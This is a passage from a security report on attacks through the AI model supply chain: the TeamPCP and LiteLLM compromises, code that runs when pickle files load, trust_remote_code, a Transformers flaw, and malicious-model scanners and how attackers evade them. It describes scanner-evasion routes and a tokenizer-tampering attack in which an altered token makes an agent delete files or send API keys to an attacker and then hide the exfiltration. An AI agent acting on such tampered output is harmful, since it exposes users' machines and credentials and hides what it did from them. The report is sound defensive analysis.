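At most 103 organisations in the set could therefore have been first exposed through LiteLLM's malicious releases. Trivy probably accounts for most of the rest, but perhaps not all, because Datadog Security Labs reports that the campaign also passed through npm and the security company Checkmarx before it reached PyPI.

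LiteLLM may have caused more than 5% of the harm. An organisation that lost one set of credentials through Trivy could have lost others through LiteLLM a few days later, and would still count among the 95%. The data also consists of files from build pipelines, where companies run Trivy. LiteLLM runs on laptops and production servers as well, and thefts from those machines would be less likely to show up. The figures still show that an organisation that never installed LiteLLM could have been affected, so it also needs to check whether its pipelines ran Trivy from 19 March onwards.

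### Exposed credentials and confirmed intrusions

SOCRadar found AWS access keys from 321 organisations and OpenAI keys from 157 in the data. An intruder could use these stolen credentials, but their presence in the data does not prove that anyone did. The number of secrets is a poor guide to severity. One organisation's 3,459 secrets came from six files, which may mean that a pipeline printed all its settings into a log. Volkswagen's entry covers 2,242 pipeline runs and contains no secrets.

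Firm evidence exists for far fewer intrusions. SOCRadar reports that CERT-EU, which handles cyberattacks on EU institutions, is highly confident that attackers got into a European Commission AWS account through the Trivy compromise. They took about 91.7 GB of compressed data. Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack in which a group called Vect used credentials from TeamPCP. Mercor, which supplies AI training data, linked its own breach to LiteLLM.

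The number could still grow, because copied credentials work until their owners revoke them. TechRadar reported that Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, tested some of the stolen keys in August and found that they still worked, even though the affected organisation insisted it had replaced them.

### TeamPCP and the arrests

TeamPCP became known in late 2025 for stealing developers' credentials and using them to plant malware in the tools those developers maintained. Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence team describes TeamPCP as "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" rather than a structured gang (Krebs, 2026, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*).

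On 26 August 2026, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that the charges include unauthorised modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime. Police allege that both men were principal participants and that TeamPCP paid them in cryptocurrency.

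After the arrests, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reported more than 1,000 compromised organisations, and *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks* (Waqas, 2026) reported over 500,000 exposed credentials and at least 300 GB of data. These figures cover all of TeamPCP's attacks, so they can't confirm or correct the August count for Trivy and LiteLLM.

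Removing two members may not stop attacks of this type. In May somebody published the source code of the third version of the Shai-Hulud worm, and TeamPCP offered $1,000 to whoever used it to carry out the largest supply-chain attack, measured by downloads of the compromised packages. The security company Dataminr considers the contest a way to recruit people and buy the access they gained. Because outsiders now have the code, finding it in an attack is weaker evidence that TeamPCP was responsible, which matters for disputed cases such as Lightning.

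### The October compromise

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's final account of its second compromise and replaces the company's earlier, partly incorrect updates. The compromise began on 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM mistakenly put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to code. The team soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

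The Agent Platform needed a GitHub token to submit the agents' changes. The company had used one belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation instead of creating a limited account. On 10 October an unidentified attacker used the master key to get into the platform and took the token, which gave control of all the company's repositories. Two-factor authentication did not stop the attacker, because the owner had already passed that check when creating the token.

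That evening the attacker added workflows to temporary branches of internal repositories and ran them to extract the secrets stored there. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of these runs minutes later. The stolen secrets included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers who could approve changes. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

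Eleven days later, on 21 October, the attacker tried to make the release pipeline take its source code from a repository whose name differed from the real one's by a hyphen. Approval rules on the release repository blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off and then pushed the change through.

Normally, one engineer had to start a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to release a version together. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

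Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and malicious container images followed at 11:46. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, but LiteLLM's team learned of it only shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, an hour and 44 minutes after its release. The images stayed up for just over two and a half hours, until 14:20, because LiteLLM first had to wake the people with access to its Docker account.

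The malicious images exposed people who had avoided the March compromise. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that labels such as `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to them, so a server set to fetch the newest image could install the malware even if nobody had requested version 1.107.0. Customers who used the company's private enterprise images were unaffected.

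Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found a credential stealer and a backdoor that both ran every time Python started. Besides the usual cloud and SSH keys, the malware took passwords saved in browsers. It also read the model providers' keys from the gateway's database, so the attacker must have designed it with LiteLLM's function in mind.

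The evidence of misuse is stronger in this case than for most organisations in the August data. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals often run AI services on stolen accounts at the owners' expense, a practice called LLMjacking. By 26 October, however, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

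### Why the rebuilt pipeline did not prevent it

After March, LiteLLM set out to fix the faults that had let Trivy steal its publishing token. Dholakia and Jaff's plan put tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, replaced permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones and pinned the versions of its pipeline tools. The company also began signing its container images so users could check where they came from.

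These changes would have made the March attack much harder to repeat, but the October attacker did not need to steal a publishing credential, because they controlled the pipeline and could publish through it. LiteLLM's *What we are changing after October 21* (2026) says that the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. As with the provenance of the first Ultralytics releases, the signature was genuine, so checking it would not have revealed that the pipeline had built the attacker's code.

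The relaxed approval rule probably did not decide the outcome, although it attracted attention. Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have weakened or removed the rule anyway, and they think this attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. The office device offered protection only as long as nobody could turn off the requirement for it through GitHub.

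The main failures were in managing credentials, not in the pipeline. LiteLLM left a key active after deciding to revoke it, and gave an experimental tool its most powerful token. Aqua had made a similar mistake in March, when it replaced its credentials but left the intruder a way back in. Both organisations knew about the exposure weeks or months before the attack, but neither checked that the old access had stopped working.

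LiteLLM responded in October by removing all members from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account and revoking the tokens for all its internal systems. In November it switched to signing releases without a stored key, so there is no signing key to steal. An attacker who controls the pipeline could still use it to sign a malicious release.

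## Model files and repository code that run when a model is loaded

The attackers who hijacked Lightning and LiteLLM had to get malicious code into a package, but a model repository gives attackers several other places to put it. Loading a model can run code from the weight file or from Python files stored next to it, though many engineers think of this step as downloading data. A flaw in the loading library can even let an attacker in through a settings file.

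### How a pickle file runs code

A trained model exists in a program's memory as Python objects. Pickle saves these objects by writing a list of instructions for rebuilding them. To load the file, Python follows the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where later instructions can use them.

Most pickle instructions are simple, such as putting a number or text on the stack. Some objects need a function to assemble them, so the REDUCE instruction calls a function with arguments from the stack. The security company 8kSec explains that an object's class can specify any function for this through its `__reduce__` method.

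A harmless pickle file could contain these five instructions:

1. Find Python's `print` function and put it on the stack.
2. Put the text "Hello from the model file" on the stack.
3. Wrap the text up as a list of arguments.
4. Call the function with those arguments.
5. Stop, and return whatever is on the stack.

Any program that loads this file prints the line at step 4, even though the program's own code has no command to print it. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs system commands, and could add the instructions for a real model so that loading appears to succeed.

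Python carries out each instruction in a pickle file before it reads the next, so code near the top runs even if the rest of the file is damaged. ReversingLabs, a software security company, tested this with a pickle that wrote a text file to disk, inserting one faulty instruction just before the end. Loading the pickle failed with an error, but only after the text file had been written.

A standard PyTorch model file is a ZIP archive containing a pickle. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the framework's save and load functions still use pickle by default. Other common Python tools, including joblib and some modes of NumPy, also load pickles, and some servers exchange them over a network. PyTorch's developers do not regard the risk that a model file will run malicious code as a bug. The project's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that "Pytorch models are programs" and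 that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code.

### What safetensors stores instead

Hugging Face developed safetensors to remove the instructions. A safetensors file starts with a short text header that lists the name, shape, number type and file position of each of the model's tensors (arrays of numbers). The rest of the file is the numbers. The loading program copies them into memory and builds the model with its own code. The format has no way to call a function, so an attacker can't put code in the file that runs when it is loaded.

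Hugging Face's main libraries now save models in the safetensors format by default, according to Pyrastra's *PyTorch 2.10 Is Out, Safetensors Joined the Foundation*, an anonymous blog post. Many older repositories still contain pickle files because nobody has converted them.

The format makes it safe to load the weights, but it cannot show who produced them or whether someone has altered them. An attacker can still publish a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. The format also doesn't cover the settings, the tokenizer or any Python files in the repository.

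Converting an old pickle file to safetensors is also risky if the file is untrusted, because the converter has to open it. In an early 2024 demonstration, the AI security company HiddenLayer showed that the public service for converting Hugging Face models to safetensors opened the original files with PyTorch's ordinary loading function, so a malicious pickle could run code on the service's machine. The service's bot account proposed converted files to other people's repositories, and TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* reports that an attacker could have used the service to hijack models.

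The security company JFrog (2025) lists several formats besides pickle that can carry code, so banning pickle does not block every model file that can run code. Models made with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, can include a "Lambda layer" of arbitrary Python, which may run when a program loads the model or first uses it to make a prediction. Some files in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on ordinary computers, can run code at the prediction stage.

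### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch kept pickle but added a loading option, `weights_only`, that limits a pickle to the types of object a set of weights needs. The original change, PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, allowed numbers, text, lists, dictionaries, tensors and a few related types. The option was off by default, so it protected only users who knew to turn it on or whose administrators had forced it on for everyone.

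In restricted mode, the loader checks every function named in the file against an approved list and stops with an error if one is not on the list. It would reject the example above at step 1, before anything could print.

PyTorch began warning users about the change of default in version 2.4 and turned the restriction on by default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). In *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki announced the change and gave a recent real-world attack as an example of the danger. An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had sabotaged training on a large cluster, partly by planting code in model checkpoints (the copies of a model that a training job saves as it runs). An insider can therefore make a cluster's own checkpoints as dangerous as a file uploaded by a stranger.

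The new default still loads ordinary weights, but it no longer loads files that contain a whole PyTorch module, with its structure as well as its numbers. Users can approve some blocked types by name. For old files with whole modules, however, PyTorch's documentation recommends turning the restriction off. That is reasonable for a file the user made, but an attacker could publish a file that fails in restricted mode and tell users to turn the restriction off.

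#### Flaws in the restricted mode

On 18 April 2025, PyTorch disclosed that a malicious file could run code even with the restriction on. The researcher Ji'an Zhou had found the flaw, CVE-2025-32434. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) lists every version before 2.6.0 as affected. The fix appears to have stopped the loading function from passing certain files to a second loader that the restriction did not cover.

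Version 2.6.0, released 11 weeks before the flaw became public, both fixed it and turned the restriction on by default. Users who relied on the new default were therefore never exposed. The flaw put users of older versions at risk if they had turned the option on themselves because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 but shows that it is not on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited.

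Zhou then found another flaw, CVE-2026-24747, that affected the new default. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), the restricted loader did not properly check some instructions or the declared size of the stored data. A malicious file could use these gaps to corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. The approved list did not block the attack because it required no forbidden function. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0. GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) shows that the flaw became public on 27 January 2026 and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation three days later.

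Both cases are disclosed flaws with no known victims. The restriction still blocks the simple attack, which anyone can carry out with a few lines of Python, so attackers must find bugs in the loader instead. Safetensors is safer because its loader interprets far less.

### Malicious pickles on Hugging Face

#### JFrog's hundred models

Security researchers have found real payloads in public models, although many look like tests. On 28 February 2024, Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* reported that JFrog had found about a hundred malicious models on the hub. About 95% were PyTorch models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, and the rest used Keras, a library closely tied to TensorFlow.

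JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes one of these models in detail. A new user called baller423 had uploaded a model named goober2, whose pickle opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Firewalls often allow such connections because they start inside the network.

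The server at the other end belonged to KREONET, a South Korean research network, which suggests the uploader was a researcher. A second account, star23, published the same code with a different server address and a warning not to download the model. JFrog connected a decoy machine containing fake secrets to the attacker's server and waited for commands, but none came before the connection ended a day later.

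Users complained about another star23 model, and Hugging Face then blocked it. JFrog takes the complaints as a sign that the model had victims, but people could also have complained after inspecting the file or seeing a warning.

Some of the hundred models JFrog counted may be tests rather than criminal attacks, and none has a confirmed victim. JFrog says it counted only models with "real, harmful payloads" and left out false positives. But in the same article it says that most "malicious" payloads on the site come from researchers or people seeking bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), and it shows one that only opens the calculator on a Mac. JFrog does not say how many of the hundred were tests.

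The same problem affects later counts. IT Brief New Zealand reports that JFrog's 2025 scan found 25 malicious models that other scanners had missed. That year, JFrog published an example of a missed threat that only opens the Windows calculator. It came from MustEr, an account that JFrog's research team had used for a test upload in 2024.

#### The nullifAI models

ReversingLabs announced two more malicious models on 6 February 2025 and named the technique "nullifAI". Each contained a reverse shell that worked on different operating systems and connected to a fixed address. The uploaders put the malicious code at the start of the pickle and left the rest broken, so the code would run before loading failed. They also packed the files in the 7z format instead of ZIP, which is probably why the hub's pickle scanner did not flag either model.

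The packing also made the models hard to use in an attack, because PyTorch's normal loading function cannot open a 7z archive. A victim would have had to unpack the file by another method first. Neither model imitated a popular one or had a name designed to mislead. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a proof of concept than a finished attack. Both were probably tests, although the reverse shells were real.

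ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain compromises, also mentions an improvement to the scanner but lists no victims.

Leaving a working reverse shell on a public site is reckless even as a test, because whoever controls the server it connects to can take over the machine of anyone who loads the file. But these finds are stronger evidence that pickle attacks are easy than that criminals were using them widely.

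### Why some models come with code

A model stored in safetensors format still needs code that defines how its weights are combined. If the user's copy of Transformers already contains the code for the model's design, then in addition to the weights, the repository needs only a settings file with the design's name and details such as the number and size of its layers.

A new model design may need a calculation that no existing version of the Transformers library supports, such as a different attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates each word to the others) or a new way to represent word order. Siddiq and colleagues point out that without the developers' code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. The developers could wait for the library to add it, but most want people to use the model straight away.

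Some model publishers put Python files in the repository, and users turn on `trust_remote_code` to load them. Transformers then downloads the files and imports those that define the model, its settings or its tokenizer. Importing a Python file runs it, and `trust_remote_code` doesn't sandbox the code or limit it to a list of permitted actions.

The setting also covers later versions of the code. If the repository's owner changes the files, the next download may bring in different code unless the user has pinned a particular revision.

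### What a study of five hubs found

Siddiq and colleagues studied how common this code is, whether it is dangerous and how well developers understand the setting. They collected repositories from five model hubs and kept the ones with a custom-code label or with files that the loading libraries run automatically, about 45,000 in total. They also recorded how each hub protected its users as of October 2025.

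| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Checks on uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | Automated scanners |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | No documented scanning |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | No documented scanning |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | No documented scanning |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Review by maintainers |

None of the five hubs runs custom code in a full sandbox. Hugging Face's "verified" badge confirms an organisation's identity but doesn't mean that anyone has audited its code. ModelScope warns users about remote code only after they have downloaded the model.

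Code from one hub can also end up on another. OpenCSG gained 3,863 custom-code repositories in August 2024, an increase the researchers attribute mainly to a new feature for copying repositories from elsewhere in bulk. If a copied repository is malicious, deleting the original may not remove the copy.

#### The code analysis

Repositories often contain scripts that aren't used to load the model, so the researchers traced function calls from the files that load first. They found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run during loading, and analysed only those. This makes their results more relevant than a scan of every file, but the tracing may have missed some files because what a Python program calls is sometimes determined only while it runs.

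They then ran three tools that look for weaknesses in code, and YARA, which looks for signs of malware. Semgrep, one of the first three, flagged 1,691 Hugging Face repositories. Nearly two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified there involved unsafe loading of data, mostly through pickle. A user who approves a repository's code may therefore be approving code that loads pickle files without PyTorch's restriction.

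Other results are less informative about security. More than 98% of the alerts from CodeQL, another of the tools, warned that a program compared secrets in a way that could leak them through timing. Siddiq and colleagues take this as a sign of poor security habits. Some of these alerts may be false positives, because security tools often treat a variable called "token" as a credential, while in a language model a token is usually a piece of text.

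YARA produced matches in 2,562 Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a file format used in 3D engineering. Most of the others were for code that checks whether it is running in a virtual machine. Malware does this to avoid analysis, but harmless software can do it too. The researchers report no confirmed malware. Their study is good evidence that tens of thousands of repositories require users to run strangers' code, but it doesn't reliably show how many of those strangers are attackers.

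#### What developers think the setting does

The researchers also read 612 discussions about the setting and its PyTorch Hub equivalent, most of them bug reports and proposed code changes on GitHub. Some developers thought the setting only allowed the library to read a model's description. Others confused it with pinning, and assumed that choosing a fixed revision also gave permission to run the code, or that giving permission also fixed the revision.

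Many developers were just trying to get a model to work. Some hosting platforms blocked custom code, and some tools did not pass on the setting that allows it, so the model failed to load even after the user had agreed to run its code. Other developers refused to turn the setting on, or could not because the rules of a public model ranking forbade it. Some of these developers downloaded the files and edited them by hand, which gave them a chance to read the code but left them to maintain their own version.

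The discussions show which misunderstandings exist but not how common they are, because people who post about a setting have usually had trouble with it, and those who turn it on without thinking don't post about it. Two researchers also agreed only moderately on which discussions were relevant, and a senior colleague resolved their disagreements.

### The Transformers flaw that ignored the setting

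Leaving `trust_remote_code` off did not always protect users either. In 2026, Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* disclosed CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers that let a model's settings file run a stranger's code without permission. The flaw resulted from three design choices.

Transformers copied every entry in the downloaded settings file into its own settings for the model, including entries meant only for the library's internal use. One of these internal entries chose the program for calculating attention. Hugging Face had also added a way to download faster attention programs, called kernels, from the hub. If the attention entry looked like the name of a hub repository, Transformers downloaded that repository and imported its Python code.

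An attacker needed one repository with the malicious code and another with an ordinary-looking model whose settings file named the first. The model could use safetensors and contain no Python files. Pluto Security built a working demonstration in which the model loaded normally and no warning appeared.

The developers had anticipated part of the problem. The library already ignored a similar public entry in downloaded files, and it removed the internal entry when saving a model, but not when loading one from someone else.

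#### Versions and fix

According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that had the optional `kernels` package. The official description, in GCVE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate, because the company identified the 29 August 2025 release that introduced the vulnerable code.

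Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March. Transformers now ignores the dangerous entry and a similar one. It also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted entries, because a list of forbidden entries works only if the developers think of every dangerous one.

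Upgrading to 5.3.0 did not solve every problem of this kind, because the consent fault that CERT/CC described remained until after version 5.8.1.

Users had little reason to upgrade quickly, because the release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a single line among routine bug fixes, and the public record of the flaw appeared only on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Around that time, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads.

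#### How many machines were exposed

The attack required the `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads before the fix. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the same period. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) repeats that larger figure, which greatly overstates the exposure because `kernels` had less than 1% as many downloads.

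Most of the 232 million downloads probably went to machines on which this attack would not have worked. Pluto Security argues that the machines with `kernels` are the ones that matter, because they have GPUs and often hold cloud credentials. This is a fair point about the value of the targets, and weekly downloads of `kernels` were rising quickly, from about 30,000 to 270,000.

The people who found the flaw demonstrated it, but Pluto Security reports no attack on real victims. GCVE's entry for September 2026 includes a forecast of about a 0.5% chance of exploitation in the following month.

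### A tokenizer that changes the model's output

A model can also cause harm without running hidden code when it loads. Language models work with numbers, so a tokenizer converts the user's text into numbered tokens and converts the model's output back into text. Hugging Face repositories usually store the list that pairs numbers with pieces of text in a plain text file called `tokenizer.json`.

Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, a report for HiddenLayer, showed that changing one entry in this list can be enough to hijack an AI agent. The model chooses the same number as before, but the tokenizer turns it into text the attacker has written. Divyanshu tried this on Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft, with three different changes:

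- An altered entry for the punctuation in web addresses sent the agent's requests through the attacker's server, which could read them and pass them on.
- An altered entry for a command that lists files made the agent delete a file instead.
- An altered entry for the bracket that ends a list of tool calls (an agent's requests to other programs) added an extra call each time. In one version, this call sent the machine's environment variables, including API keys, to the attacker's server. The server's reply then told the model not to mention it.

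Safetensors offers no protection, because it stores the weights and the attacker changes the token list, which is in a separate file. Turning off `trust_remote_code` doesn't help either, since the altered file contains no Python code for the library to import. The attack also works with ONNX, another model format, and with GGUF, which keeps the token list in the same file as the weights. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, normally doesn't change the list, so models fine-tuned from a tampered model inherit the attacker's change.

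The attack works only if the attacker persuades people to use a tampered copy or gains permission to change the original. The most serious effects also require an agent that carries out the model's commands without further checks. A chatbot with no tools could show its users a false link, but it could not delete their files. The cloud security company Aviatrix says that models run through Hugging Face's own Inference API are unaffected. Aviatrix also calls the finding an "incident", but HiddenLayer's report describes only demonstrations, with no known victims.

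No software update fixes the problem, because the tokenizer library is designed to use the list in the file. NVIDIA, which described a similar weakness, notes that every piece of text should have exactly one number but that common tokenizers don't enforce this. Enforcing it would probably not have stopped Divyanshu's changes, since the replacement text was unlikely to match any other entry. ControlPlane reports that HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner for this attack at the time. Divyanshu recommends signing the whole model package or checking it for changes. A user could also detect a tampered copy by comparing the tokenizer's hash with that of the original developer's file, as long as the original was clean.

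## How well scanners catch malicious models

Many popular models still come as pickle files, so model hubs scan uploads and warn users about files that look dangerous. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Pickle seems to be getting less common in new models, as *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in only 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026.

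Scanners catch most crude attacks, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed them. Nearly all the files that scanners flag are harmless.

### Reading a pickle file without loading it

A scanner can read a pickle file's instructions without running them. It first has to find the pickle, which is often inside an archive, then translate the instructions into readable form and pick out those that fetch Python functions. In the earlier example of a file that prints a greeting, it would detect that step 1 fetches `print`. Scanners differ in how they classify such a fetch as dangerous or safe.

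The simplest method is to check a model against a list of forbidden functions, such as those that run system commands. The open-source scanners ModelScan and PickleScan rely mainly on such lists. They miss any dangerous function that isn't listed, and they can flag harmless uses of listed functions. A common cause of false alarms is `getattr`, which fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but many image-recognition models need it to load.

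Some tools use a list of permitted functions and reject everything else. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes one such list, which may include only functions that cannot run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects or start loading another pickle. PyTorch's restricted loading mode also relies on a list of permitted functions. The drawback is that harmless models with unusual parts fail the check.

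Data-flow analysis follows what a file does with a function after fetching it, so it can distinguish a `getattr` that fetches part of an image model from one that fetches a system command. JFrog's scanner uses a related method. It extracts the code hidden in a model, converts it back into readable form and examines how the code uses each suspicious function.

Trial loading runs the model in a sandbox and records the operating system calls it makes, such as those that open a network connection or start another program. Disguising a function's name doesn't hide these calls. But the tool records only what happens during the trial, so it can miss malicious code that waits for a certain input or needs software the sandbox lacks.

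### What Hugging Face runs

Hugging Face checks every uploaded file with ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and a version of PickleScan, which scans for pickle imports. It also displays results from JFrog, the antivirus service VirusTotal, and Guardian, a scanner made by the security company Protect AI. JFrog and Protect AI both say they go beyond matching names by analysing the code in a file and what it could do.

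Hugging Face's version of PickleScan checks functions against a forbidden list and a permitted list. If a function is on neither, the site shows the function's name and leaves the user to judge. Qin and colleagues checked the results for 8,859 recent, popular pickle files and found 5,840 labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Users who see a caution on about a third of such files will probably learn to ignore it.

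Some files have no scan result. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified, 685 (7%) had no valid result, including one from IBM with 2.6 million monthly downloads.

### Six tools on the same models

The fairest comparison uses Kellas and colleagues' test set of 252 harmless and 84 malicious models. They tested four tools on it. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) later tested others, including their own trial-loading tool, ModelShield.

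| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 (89%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| PickleScan | Mainly forbidden list | 79 (94%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permitted list | 84 (100%) | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Permitted list for each library | 84 (100%) | 51 (20.2%) |
| ModelTracer | Trial loading | 44 (52%) | 0 |
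| ModelShield | Trial loading | 47 (56%) | 0 |

The permitted lists blocked every attack but also many harmless models. Trial loading raised no false alarms but missed nearly half of the malicious files.

ModelShield's 37 misses are less alarming than they look, because in 23 cases the code ran but did nothing harmful. Sixteen of those files only printed text. Five other files needed packages that were missing from the test machine, and ModelShield caught all five after Ali and Case installed the packages. Four targeted Windows, while the tool runs on Linux, and another four were broken or incomplete. The last contained no malicious code, as Qin and colleagues confirmed, so the tools that flagged all 84 files each raised one false alarm.

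Scanners probably do better on this set than they would in practice, because 82 of its 84 malicious models came from two earlier scanning projects. Malicious models that every scanner misses rarely get into such collections.

#### A permitted list for each library

PyTorch's restricted loader uses one general list of allowed functions, which omits some that many specialised libraries need. Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, derives a separate list from each library's source code. It starts with the class that defines the library's models and works out which types of object such a model can contain. It then adds the functions needed to rebuild those objects. During loading, PickleBall replaces any function not on the list with a harmless stand-in, and stops the program only if the model calls the stand-in.

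PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%), while PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 157. Most of PickleBall's failures involved two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, whose files refer to the same function by different names. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to produce a library's list, and enforcing the list made loading about 2% slower.

PickleBall needs some manual work. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before the tool could analyse them, and users must know which library a model belongs to. An attacker might also combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although the researchers knew of no such attack.

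### How malicious files get past scanners

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated three weaknesses in four scanners: the open-source versions of PickleScan and ModelScan, Hugging Face's own PickleScan service, and Protect AI's scanning service on Hugging Face.

A scanner may not open a file the same way as the program that loads it. Machine-learning frameworks accept pickles inside many kinds of archive and compressed file, some of them obsolete. The researchers found 22 such ways to load a pickle in five frameworks and tested each with an easily recognised malicious command. All four scanners missed the command in 19 cases. The nullifAI models' unusual packaging probably evaded scanners for the same reason.

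Scanners can also fail on a damaged file that Python still loads. Liu and colleagues designed nine faults that made a scanner, or the archive reader it relied on, stop with an error. Seven got past all four scanners. A hub that shows no warning when a scan fails can therefore let through a malicious file that still works.

The third weakness is that nobody can list every dangerous function. Many ordinary functions in Python's standard library and in popular packages call a dangerous one internally. Liu and colleagues found 133 functions useful to an attacker by searching with automated code analysis and a language model, then adding others by hand. Protect AI's scanner, the best of the four, missed 89% of them, and the others missed nearly all. The language model wrote 108 attacks that appeared to work, and 104 proved valid, so finding substitutes for forbidden functions no longer takes much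 expert labour.

Developers fixed some of these problems. Protect AI paid the researchers $6,000 and updated its scanner, and the Keras team closed one of the routes. NVIDIA fixed one route in NeMo, its framework for building AI models, but put off fixing another, saying "we are currently unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable". When Ali and Case tested newer scanners on a sample of the published techniques, PickleScan caught 11 of 15 functions but only three of ten packaging methods. Several of the 15 functions were already well known to be dangerous, so the score of 11 overstates how much PickleScan has improved.

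On 27 March 2026, a model with a working reverse shell appeared on Hugging Face, packaged in an old PyTorch format that Liu and colleagues had described. The hub's scanners did not flag it for three days, and it had been downloaded 108 times by the time ModelShield found it. Ali and Case call this the first documented use of the technique in the wild and report no confirmed victims. The account's name, LQCTestingSpace, suggests the upload was a test.

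#### When a permitted name hides other code

Allowlists hold up much better against attackers who search for unlisted functions, but they assume that an allowed name still refers to the original function. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) demonstrates an attack that breaks this assumption. The victim first installs a malicious package that replaces a trusted Python component. The model then calls that component by its usual name, and the replacement runs the attacker's code.

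Researchers put an attack that replaces a trusted component into 1,000 ordinary models and tested five open-source tools. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none, PyTorch's restricted loader caught 39, ModelTracer caught 821, and Fickling caught all 1,000. The paper's 63% evasion rate is an average across these tools, whose individual rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The restricted loader stopped every attempt by two other versions of the attack, which used unfamiliar packages or files instead of replacing a trusted component.

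There is much less evidence about hubs because the researchers uploaded only a few samples. The version with the replaced component got past all five scanners on Hugging Face, while PickleScan marked the other two as suspicious. The paper also counts three more hubs as evaded, but two had no model scanner and the third did not scan the upload.

This attack requires the victim to have already installed the attacker's package, which could do harm without any model. But splitting the attack between the package and the model makes each look less suspicious than a single file containing the whole attack. Model pages often tell users to install extra packages, so a victim could plausibly install the attacker's.

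JFrog found a simpler way to split an attack across two models. A model that Hugging Face had marked as safe downloaded a second, malicious model when it loaded. Checking the first file for dangerous commands could not reveal what was in the second.

### Judging what a function is for

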